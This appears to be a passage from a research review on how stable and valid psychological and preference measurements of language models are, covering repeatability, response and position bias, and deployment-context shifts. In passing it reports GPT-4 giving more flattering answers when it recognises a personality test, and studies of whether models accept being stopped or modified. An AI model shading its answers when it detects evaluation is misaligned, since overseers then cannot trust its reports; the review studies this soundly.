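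Models' tendencies look more stable when the format stays fixed. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* put each item in its own conversation and used one standard set of instructions. A classifier trained on four of the five runs correctly identified which of nine models had produced the answers in the fifth about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. So models can differ reliably in one format even if their scores shift when the format changes.

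### One run or an average of several

Reliability figures also depend on whether they describe one run or an average. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly gave a personality questionnaire to language models and to AutoGen and CAMEL, two software frameworks for building agents around a model. The first tests used a neutral prompt. Later prompts added a situation, such as being in a bar or having lost a job.

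| System | One run, neutral | One run, with situation | Average, neutral | Average, with situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The values are ICCs for each system's own pattern of high and low scores, so they do not measure differences between systems.

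The gap between the single-run and averaged figures follows from the Spearman-Brown formula. For GPT-4o-mini, a single-run value of 0.67 gives (5 × 0.67) / (1 + 4 × 0.67) = 0.91 for the average of five runs, as in the table. The 0.91 applies when a researcher describes a model by its average over five runs, and the 0.67 applies when someone will see only one run.

Adding a situation lowered every figure. For a single run of Gemini, the share of variation that did not repeat rose from 4% to 14%. Two features of the study probably made the scores look steadier than they were. Yu and colleagues reran tests whose averaged ICC was 0.8 or lower, which partly explains the high averages. The prompts with a situation also listed the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, which could have encouraged it to repeat them.

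AutoGen, running on GPT-4o-mini, had a single-run repeatability of 0.93, compared with 0.67 for the model alone. The software and prompts around a model can therefore change its repeatability. A system can also be highly repeatable and still respond strongly to its situation. AutoGen's conscientiousness score had a neutral level of roughly 46 to 50 and fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

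### Playing an assigned character

Many researchers use persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a described character. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and included a default condition with no character. In each of 3,473 conversations, a model described a workday and filled in a questionnaire about its symptoms, scored from 0 to 36. Three of the seven models then rated every description, including their own, without knowing which character it was meant to show. On a sample of 20 descriptions, their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

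Differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for only 6.8% of the variance in the self-reports and 7.2% in the observers' ratings. The assigned character accounted for about 90% of the variance in both.

This figure is low partly because the characters were so different. The average self-report was 1.2 for the low-symptom character and 29.0 for the high-symptom one, so variation of a few points between conversations looks small by comparison.

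The result also doesn't show that the models themselves have stable tendencies. The prompt describes the character's symptoms, so a model can get the same score each time by following the description. Differences between models accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in self-reports. Testing a model's own tendencies requires runs without an assigned character. In the default condition, self-reports had a standard deviation of 4.45, larger than for any of the characters. The standard deviation was 6.28 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

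A character can also fade during a conversation without the model's self-reports showing it. In a second experiment, the models talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner. Self-reports barely changed between turns 6 and 18, but observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom character and 2.4 points for the moderate one. The high-symptom character's ratings fell by 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.6 with Claude. The observers agreed less with one another by the end, which makes the later ratings less precise but does not explain why the average fell.

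### Repeated choices

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires, which measure how consistently a model rates itself. Ratings that change whenever the questions are reordered are a weak basis for predicting behavior. But unstable ratings do not show that behavior is unstable, and the ADHD experiment shows that a model's ratings can stay steady while its behavior changes. Testing whether behavior is stable requires repeating and rewording the choices a model is asked to make.

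Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, ran the most thorough test of this kind. A model chose between a sure payment and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens (imaginary game money) and otherwise nothing. The sure payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faced each amount 50 times. The score is the certainty equivalent, the sure payment at which the model is indifferent between the two options. A lower score means more caution, because the model gives up the gamble for less.

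The researchers then reworded the prompt in 37 ways without changing the information. In 31 other versions, they added a sentence that should not affect the choice, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. The table shows how far the certainty equivalent moved, in tokens, so higher numbers mean less stability.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
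|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard deviation) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of the two options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

By these measures, Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although the paper's discussion describes it as the most stable. The first figure is not directly comparable with the others, which give the largest difference between versions. Among dozens of rewordings, some large differences would arise by chance. The figures for rewordings and added sentences also exclude the 20% of versions that varied most. The effects of option order and of showing payments together are harder to attribute to chance, because each compares only two versions and the differences are three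 to five times the standard deviation.

The other three models' choices hardly changed, but this may not reflect a lasting attitude to risk. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, and a model that calculates this and compares it with the payment will make the same choice whatever the wording. Results from 15 OpenAI models support this explanation. Newer generations were more stable and also came closer to choosing by average value. Older models chose by average value more often when prompted to reason or shown all the payments together, both of which make the calculation easier.

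In more realistic scenarios, models were sometimes cautious and still very stable, particularly when the prompt stated a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing. Rewording changed their choices more when a low result had no stated consequence. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that stability comes from applying one clear rule, whether to maximize the average or never to cross a threshold. A test of risk-taking should therefore include questions that no obvious rule settles.

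Stability in the token game also did not guarantee the same choices for larger sums. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral toward risk when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept a sure payment about 8% below the gamble's average value.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded choices that involve no such calculation, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolor out of the rain first. Four models answered 262 questions, each in an original and a reworded version. The rewording produced no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the subject, such as the dog, first. This is encouraging evidence of stability, although one rewording per question is a much weaker test than 37. If every model nearly always puts the dog first, the result also provides little information about how models differ.

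### Signs of a misleading result

A report can make a model look steadier than it is in several ways:

- It uses only one wording. In the ADHD study, the moderate character's average self-report was 21.1 when the prompt described the symptoms in words, but 15.1 when it gave them as ratings. Repeating either version 50 times would not have revealed the gap.
- It uses only one order of answer options. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that most models answered alternative forms of three questionnaires about as consistently as people do. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the models' answers became much less consistent.
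- It gives only averages. A model that always takes a gamble under one wording and never under another has the same average, 50%, as a model that chooses at random every time. The report should give the variation between runs separately from the variation between wordings.
- It counts rewordings as independent questions. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions about whether a model would accept being stopped or modified. The analysis treats these as 30 independent observations, not 180, because answers to versions of the same question tend to be alike.
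- It compares wordings tested at different times. The nine-model questionnaire study used its first set of instructions in April 2026 and its second in June, so silent updates may have caused some of the differences.
- It tests only one reasoning setting. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked much like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share rose.

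## Separating a tendency from a habit of answering

A program that answers "agree" to every statement on a personality questionnaire will get the same scores even if someone repeats, reorders or rewords the statements. But it will agree both that it is introverted and that it is extraverted, so its answers contain no information about how sociable it is. Likewise, if a program always picks option B, its choices don't show whether it prefers what one option says over another.

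Response bias can favor one end of a rating scale as well as one labeled option. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, 2023) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often agreed with statements that contradict each other, whereas people on average did not. Repeating the test can't reveal this bias. The usual remedy is to include reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees out of habit will agree with both.

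### Calculating the trait and the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put this idea into an equation. A model's answer x to one item is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

- m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- θ (theta) is the model's level of the trait, on the same scale.
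- k is the direction of the item, +1 if it is forward-keyed and −1 if it is reverse-keyed.
- b is the model's response bias. A positive b raises all its answers, and a negative b lowers them.
- The error is everything else that affects the answer to that particular item.

Errors roughly cancel out over many items. The average answer is then θ + b on forward items and 2m − θ + b on reverse items. A stronger trait moves these two averages apart, while a stronger bias moves both in the same direction. If F is the average answer to the forward items and R the average answer to the reverse items, then

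θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose two models answer the same questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Forward average (F) | Reverse average (R) | Trait (θ) | Bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 + 0/2 = 3 | 8/2 − 3 = 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 + 2/2 = 4 | 6/2 − 3 = 0 |

Model A is at the midpoint of the trait but adds a point to every answer, while model B has more of the trait and no bias. A questionnaire with only forward items would give both models a 4.

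Standard scoring subtracts each answer to a reverse item from 6, so that a high score always means more of the trait. Model A's 4 on the reverse items becomes a 2. With equal numbers of forward and reverse items, its overall score is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, which is correct. With eight forward items and two reverse ones, the score is 3.6. Model A's score can therefore fall anywhere between 2 and 4 depending on the mix of items, while model B scores 4 on any mix.

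Researchers sometimes forget to reverse-score answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) corrected their earlier study of how well models imitate survey respondents, which had compared reversed human answers to 13 items with unreversed model answers. Fixing this changed the ranking of the models.

Checking both directions can also overturn a conclusion. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models yes-or-no questions about legal texts. One version asked whether the model agreed with a statement, such as that a contract clause is valid, and another asked whether it disagreed. Braun concluded that in English the models lean toward "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. But if a model has no response bias, its percentages of "yes" answers to the two versions should add up to 100. In Braun's data they add up to 98 for GPT-4o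 and to between 120 and 130 for the other four models, so those four leaned toward "yes". Braun used the wrong baseline, comparing "no" answers in the "disagree" version with how often the models had rejected the statement in a neutral version, although a "no" to "do you disagree?" accepts the statement.

### Swapping labels and positions

Choices between options need the same check. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a gamble, and the gamble is always option B. If the model picks B 90% of the time, it will appear to favor risk. The researcher can test this by making the gamble option A in half of the problems. In those problems, a model that tends to choose gambles will switch to A, while a model that tends to answer B will still pick B, which is now the sure payment.

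The equations above also apply here, with the share of B choices replacing the average answer and 0.5 as the midpoint. If the model picks B 90% of the time under both labelings, its risk preference is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.9)/2 = 0.5, which is neutral, and its bias is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it picks B 90% of the time when B is the gamble and 10% of the time when B is the sure payment, its risk preference is 0.9 and its bias is 0.

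A model can also favor a position, such as the option that comes first. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, separated this habit from a preference for certain labels. They showed a 2023 version of GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of two sets, B or C, was closer to the third, or farther from it. They had drawn the sets at random, so an unbiased model would choose each label and each position half the time. GPT-4 chose B over C in 74% of cases and whichever of the two was listed first in 63%. With the prompt that produced the most bias, which listed B before C, it chose B 92% of the time.

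Two simple remedies failed to remove the bias. Replacing the letters with symbols such as % and * reduced the preference for a label, but GPT-4 then chose the first-listed set 73% of the time, compared with 54% when the sets had letters. Telling the model that the order and labels were random made almost no difference. Taking the majority answer over all 32 versions of the prompt did remove it. For researchers who can't run so many versions, Brucks and Toubia recommend at least balancing order and labels.

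A choice between a sure payment and a gamble has four versions:

| Version | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: sure payment | B: gamble |
| 2 | A: gamble | B: sure payment |
| 3 | B: sure payment | A: gamble |
| 4 | B: gamble | A: sure payment |

A model that always picks B takes the gamble in versions 1 and 4, and one that always picks the first option takes it in versions 2 and 4. Only a model with a tendency to gamble takes it in all four. Averaging versions 1 and 2 is enough to cancel either habit, provided the habit is equally strong in both. Versions 1 and 3 are not enough, because they swap the labels but both list the gamble second. A model that always picks the second option would take the gamble in both and appear risk-seeking.

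A model's choice can depend more on an answer's position than on its label. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) tested a model after training intended to reduce both effects. On JudgeBench, where the model judges other models' answers, its choices stayed consistent in 79.0% of cases when only the labels changed and in 45.5% when only the order changed.

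Swapping the order of the options doubles the number of prompts for a two-option question, but it is usually a better use of a budget than repeating one order. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values, cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared the two approaches at equal cost. Varying the order gave more reliable judgments, though the gain was only 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT. Didenko and colleagues also point out that if the option that counts toward the score always appears in the same place, each model's preference for that place is added to its score. This can change the ranking of the models.

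A model can average 50% across the original and swapped versions either by choosing at random or by always picking B, so researchers should also report how often it chose the same content in both. That rate is about 50% for a model that chooses at random and zero for one that always picks B.

Newer models are much less affected by the position of the answer when a question has a correct one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer on a multiple-choice exam to each position from A to D. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, varied by as much as 57 percentage points. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2 to 8 points in English, depending on the prompt, but by as much as 21 points in Chinese. Extended reasoning almost eliminated the problem in the DeepSeek models they tested.

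These results may not carry over to questions about preferences. A capable model can pick out a correct answer wherever it appears, but when both options are acceptable, even a slight preference for one position can determine the choice. In the gambling experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues, reversing the options had no effect on three recent models but clearly shifted the choices of Claude Opus 5, so the check is still worth running.

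### Differences between 56 models

Meyer and colleagues used their equation to break down the differences between models' results on psychological tests. They tested 46 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and 10 proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five were personality scales from a 300-item questionnaire, covering openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other 24, from a second source, measured attitudes to risk, mostly by questionnaire but in three cases through choices between gambles or payments. In the main analysis, each model answered every item in a new conversation at temperature zero. For comparison, the researchers used existing answers from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

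They first correlated respondents' forward and reverse averages. The correlation will be negative if people differ mainly in how anxious they are, because those who agree more with the worry items will agree less with the calm ones. It will be positive if people differ mainly in how readily they agree, because those who agree more with one set of items will also agree more with the other.

| Measure | People | Models |
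|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reverse averages, five personality traits | −0.82 to −0.69 | +0.61 to +0.81 |
| Share of differences between respondents due to response bias | 9–16% | 81–90% |
| Correlation between the proportion of reverse items and apparent reliability, 29 instruments | −0.41 | −0.95 |

For every personality trait, the correlation was clearly negative in people and clearly positive in models. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items only reduced the models' correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74. Difficulty with negation doesn't explain the pattern either, since removing reverse items that contained words like "not" barely changed it.

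The second row of the table expresses the forward-reverse correlations as percentages, which are easier to interpret but are not separate evidence. Under the equation, the share due to bias is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation. A correlation of +0.61 gives a share of about 81%, and one of −0.82 gives 9%.

The third row concerns Cronbach's alpha, which many papers offer as proof of a good measurement. Alpha is high when respondents who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the others. On scales with few or no reverse items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally read as evidence of a real trait. As the proportion of reverse items approached one half, alpha fell to about zero. On one behavioral task, it was −0.52.

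Response bias explains this drop. When all the items point the same way, a model that agrees with everything scores high on all of them, so the items seem to measure the same thing. On a balanced scale, the same model scores high on half of the items and, after standard scoring, low on the other half. If the answers had depended only on the trait, the proportion of reverse items would have made no difference. People's scores also became somewhat less consistent as that proportion rose, but their consistency remained well above zero on balanced scales.

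The relationship held in all ten ways of presenting the tests, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. These differed in whether the model could see earlier items, whether the researchers reversed the answer options, and whether they used the model's written answer or its probabilities for each answer. The relationship was about equally strong in small and large open models.

Proprietary models were less biased than open ones. On a measure where 0 means no bias, they averaged 0.23 over the instruments with both kinds of items, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. The human figure is a demanding standard because averaging over thousands of people cancels out opposite tendencies to agree and disagree. The proprietary models were about as biased as a typical individual on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.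 Among the open models, larger ones were not significantly less biased.

Meyer and colleagues found the same link between balance and consistency in behavioral tasks, and bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30). But the behavioral evidence comes from only three tasks. In one of them, the position of the risky option coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses. A model that avoids risk when it can gain and accepts it when it can lose, as many people do, would appear to favor one position.

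### How far the conclusion reaches

The study gives strong reason to distrust any ranking of models from a human questionnaire with mostly forward items. Its title makes the stronger claim that the models' apparent profiles are largely an artifact of measurement. How far the evidence supports that claim depends on several features of the design.

The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, so, like repeatability, it would not reflect a trait that all 56 models shared. The models do not seem to have shared a strong trait, because most of their trait estimates were close to the midpoint. Still, a figure for the whole group can't rule out a clear trait in any one model.

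The instruments were also written for people, and some items, such as "I like to go to parties", hardly apply to a language model. Other items are opposites for people but not for models. An assistant that is brief with one user and talkative with another might reasonably agree with both "I say little" and "I talk a lot". The equation would count this as response bias, although the answers depend on what the items say.

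Temperature zero may have exaggerated the bias, because it turns a slight leaning toward one option into choosing that option every time. The pattern persisted when the researchers used the models' probabilities, which suggests that temperature is not the whole explanation. However, they tested the proprietary models on the risk instruments only with reasoning turned off, even though reasoning reduces position bias on exam questions. Ten proprietary models are also too few for firm conclusions about the systems most people use.

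Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. They note that training may produce stable tendencies, such as helpfulness or sycophancy, and that tests designed for language models may detect tendencies that human questionnaires miss. They also suggest an easy but untested remedy, which is to reverse the answer scale on half of the items, so that 5 means "agree" on some and "disagree" on others. Reversing it on all items did not help, because the same habit still affected every answer.

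### Answers that make a good impression

Reverse items don't remove every distortion. A model that favors socially desirable answers will agree with "I keep my promises" and disagree with "I forget my duties". Its two averages move apart as they would if it were conscientious, so the trait score from the equation includes this bias.

GPT-4 seems to have given more flattering answers when it could tell that it was taking a personality test, even without instructions to do so. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), the shift averaged 0.81 points with the standard items and was still 0.38 points when all items were reverse-keyed.

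Asking models to choose between two equally flattering statements works better than asking them to rate statements on a scale. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested both formats on nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which played 50 invented characters with known personalities. The models filled in the same questionnaire twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly toward the more desirable answer. When the models instead had to pick the more accurate of two equally flattering statements about different traits, only 4 of the 45 combinations still shifted.

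However, scores from the paired statements matched the assigned characters somewhat less well, perhaps partly because pairing halved the number of answers. The experiment also shows how much models can distort their answers when asked to impress, which may be more than they do without being asked. A flattering self-description could also be accurate, and deciding whether it is requires evidence about behavior.

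### Individuality in particular judgments

Kriegmair looked for differences between models in a place that personality questionnaires ignore, their judgments of individual words. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or masculine each word's meaning is. Each model gave every rating five times, with random word choice turned on, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. The analysis splits each rating into the overall average plus four parts:

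rating = overall average + shared judgment + model's offset + item-specific difference + noise

Suppose the overall average on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine) is 4, and models on average rate "thunder" at 5. The shared judgment for that word is +1. If one model rates words half a point higher on average than the others do, its offset is +0.5, and its expected rating for "thunder" is 5.5. If its five ratings of "thunder" average 6.5, the remaining +1 is its item-specific difference.

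On average, shared judgment accounted for 32.1% of the variance and item-specific differences for 16.9%. The item-specific share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. In simulated data without such differences, this share never exceeded 0.033%, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

These differences also formed a pattern across the scales. Kriegmair predicted a model's item-specific differences on one scale from those on the other 13. Predictions from the model's own differences explained between 1.7 and 3.4 times as much variance as predictions from other models' differences. A model therefore departs from the consensus in a recognizable way. The offset already accounts for any general habit of giving high or low numbers, so such a habit can't explain the pattern.

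This is consistent with the finding that response bias dominates on personality scales, because the two studies measure different things. A trait such as caution is a tendency in one direction across many situations. Item-specific differences average out to about zero over all the words, so they have no overall direction. They resemble a person's particular tastes and associations more than a character trait. Two models could be equally cautious overall but consistently differ in which situations they treat with caution. In an ordinary consistency test, this difference would add to the model-by-context interaction variance and lower the repeatability of caution.

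Models differed substantially in their overall ratings of how strongly words relate to morality. These offsets are ambiguous because models with higher ratings may habitually choose higher numbers, or they may judge more things to be morally significant. Distinguishing the two would require a reversed version of the scale, which the study did not include. The paper's label "trait" can also mislead, because it refers to the judgments that all the models share, not to a characteristic of any one model.

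Kriegmair leaves open whether the item-specific differences persist when words appear in context, and whether they predict a model's behavior. For example, a model that rates "thunder" as unusually masculine may or may not write different stories about storms.

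## Changing the setting in which a model makes a choice

A tendency can hold when researchers reword a question, swap its labels and reverse its options, but still disappear when the model is doing a different job. In ordinary use, this job, called the deployment context, varies. Few users ask a chatbot which of two countries has better "vibes", but the model may have to decide while drafting a travel video or a school essay. Unlike a persona prompt, the deployment context specifies what the model should produce but not what character it should play.

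### The case for stable preferences

The strongest evidence for lasting preferences comes from choices between pairs of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

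They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for choices that vary between runs. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. If x has an average utility of 1.5 and y has 0.5, and both variances are 0.5, the distance is 1 and the model should choose x 84% of the time.

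Utilities can fit a model's choices well only if the choices are coherent. If a model prefers a parrot to $100, $100 to a cat, and a cat to a parrot, no set of utilities can reproduce all three preferences. Random choices would form a cycle like this in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. The largest models also tended to follow their utilities outside the A/B format. When a question allowed any answer, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

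The utilities stayed similar when Mazeika and colleagues changed the form of the questions. They asked the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, in different phrasings, with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and inside long software-engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, but the researchers ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found similar coherence in seven newer models. Utilities estimated from some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the others.

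The engineering logs come closest to a test of deployment context, but the model's choices had nothing to do with the software. Unlike a news article or a school essay, the logs also gave the model no reason to consider a different reader or purpose.

### Five settings for the same choice

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task a model was doing when it made a choice. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) chose between two options at a time while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog (video diary) script. In a fifth, neutral setting, they got only the question. For the writing tasks, the prompt had a line before the options naming the task and a line after them with an instruction to do the task and state a choice. The model could write up to 768 tokens before answering.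 The study collected over 1.2 million choices in total.

The first experiment compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective (which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture), and two were more objective (which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy). For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of settings, for a total of 300 comparisons. The choices shifted significantly in 111 of them (37%), whereas chance alone would produce about 15. The share was 40% for the subjective questions and 31% for the more objective ones.

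These percentages measure how often the researchers detected a shift, not how large it was. On the subjective questions, Llama 3.3 70B moved a country by an average of about one place out of 15 between settings, and by six at most. Its rankings in different settings had an average correlation of 0.92.

To compare the setting with smaller changes, the researchers also reworded the prompts and varied the temperature for this model.

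| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Comparisons with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Setting | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The result for temperature is what chance would produce. The comparison with wording is not decisive because the researchers tried only one alternative, such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. Testing more rewordings, like the 37 that Mikaelson and colleagues used for gambles, would have given more chances to find a large shift. But on the subjective questions, changing the wording also shifted rankings less than changing the setting did. The average correlation was 0.98 between rankings from the two wordings and 0.92 between settings.

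Some of the shifts had the same direction in every model. An earlier study by Kerche and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT favors the Global North, a group of mostly wealthier countries. Llama 3.3 70B also favored the North on the subjective questions in the neutral setting, ranking the average Northern country 2.7 places above the average Southern one, but the gap was only 0.7 places in a vlog script. All five models favored the North more than their own average in the neutral setting and less in the vlog. But on the objective questions, Llama 3.3 70B ranked all seven Northern countries above all eight Southern ones in every setting.

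A bare question is therefore one setting among several. The models' reasoning in the neutral setting was also formal and used words such as "perhaps" unusually often. Auditors who ask only bare questions would measure each model near the northern end of its range and might report the result as the model's general bias.

### What one outcome is worth in terms of another

The second experiment applied the method of Mazeika and colleagues to 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, money gained or owed, animals saved, powers for AI systems and world events. The broad ordering hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. Nuclear war and mass extinction ranked near the bottom in every setting. A claim that a model prefers saving lives to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it, would hold across these settings.

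The finer ordering was less stable. On average, 60.8% of the 50 outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. This share is high partly because five settings form ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to qualify. Across all the pairwise comparisons, 21.9% showed a significant change in rank, and an outcome moved by an average of 2.5 places. Shifts were most common for outcomes about animals (34%) and human life (24%), and least common for world events (7%).

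Some small shifts between settings matter for safety claims. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three settings.

Mazeika and colleagues had also used utilities to calculate exchange rates. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Trhlik and colleagues calculated a simpler rate, the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. If preventing a death has a utility of 4 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 2, preventing the death is worth twice as much as the money. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across settings was 2.47 times the lowest.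 For human life measured against large sums of money, the figure was 1.89.

The 2.47 figure probably overstates how much preferences changed. It comes from the two most extreme of five estimates, and the typical difference between two settings was 1.55-fold. The ratios also depend on the zero point, which is "no change". If a model comes to like "no change" one point less, utilities of 4 and 2 become 5 and 3, and their ratio falls from 2 to 1.67, even though the model's preference between the two outcomes is as strong as before. Something like this may have happened with Mistral, which strongly disliked the status quo when writing for Reddit.

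Qwen's median ratio also changed more across settings when it could write before choosing (more than twofold) than when it had to answer immediately (1.36-fold). The exchange rates depended on the setting in both cases, so a figure such as "ten lives for one" needs a description of the task that produced it.

### From choosing an outcome to working for it

A larger change of context is to observe whether a model's preferences affect its work instead of asking what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman gave their seven models writing and translation tasks in the form of a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each model produced one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Three judge models then compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

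Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to make an effort, entries won 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better. Consequences could also affect how well they wrote, since entries written for a clearly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

The model may have had no reason to write worse for low-ranked outcomes because many of them were still good, such as saving lives in a country it ranked lower. Even so, utilities that predicted about 94% of choices did not predict the quality of the work. A coherent ranking is evidence about further choices of the same kind, but researchers have to observe other behavior directly to learn about it.

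### Whether models keep their order

In both experiments, Trhlik and colleagues compared each model with itself. They also ran a smaller, exploratory analysis to find out whether a model that is more joyful or agreeable than others in one setting remains so in another. Nine models wrote 22,500 texts on 100 topics in the same five settings, and automatic classifiers scored each text for six emotions and five personality traits.

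Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings, averaged 0.66 over the 11 traits. Random rankings across five settings would average 0.2. A W of 0.66 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.58 between the rankings in each pair of settings, so the models partly kept their order across settings. Agreement was highest for surprise (0.90) and lowest for fear (0.36). The vlog changed the order most.

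Averaged across traits, differences between models accounted for about 40% of the variance in the scores, and shifts between settings that all models shared accounted for another 40%. The model-by-context interaction accounted for the remaining 19.8%. These proportions varied widely by trait. For example, the setting accounted for 71% of the variance in joy, while the model accounted for 69% of the variance in disgust.

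However, the models' scores were so close together that tiny changes could reorder them. Half of the average scores were within 0.3 percentage points of the score for a reference text on the same topic. Also, seven of the nine models were versions of Llama or Qwen. The analysis is a reason to distrust leaderboards of such traits, but weak evidence that any model's character changes between settings.

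### Irrelevant details and the recognition of tests

Shaw and colleagues preceded moral dilemmas with anecdotes that were supposed to be irrelevant, whereas Trhlik and colleagues varied something that could reasonably affect a choice. Shaw's team used 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. Unpleasant texts generally made models less likely to follow moral rules and more likely to condemn other people, similar to the effects some psychologists have reported in people exposed to noise or bad smells.

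The largest drop, over 30% for Llama 3.2 3B, was only partly due to the text's unpleasantness. Neutral and pleasant texts also made this model less likely to choose the moral option, and for every model the average drop from neutral to unpleasant texts was much smaller than 30%. A researcher who adds a setting to a prompt therefore needs a control text of similar length. Otherwise, the effect of adding any text may be mistaken for an effect of its content.

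Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect, and in two models it made the effect larger. Letting the models reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it.

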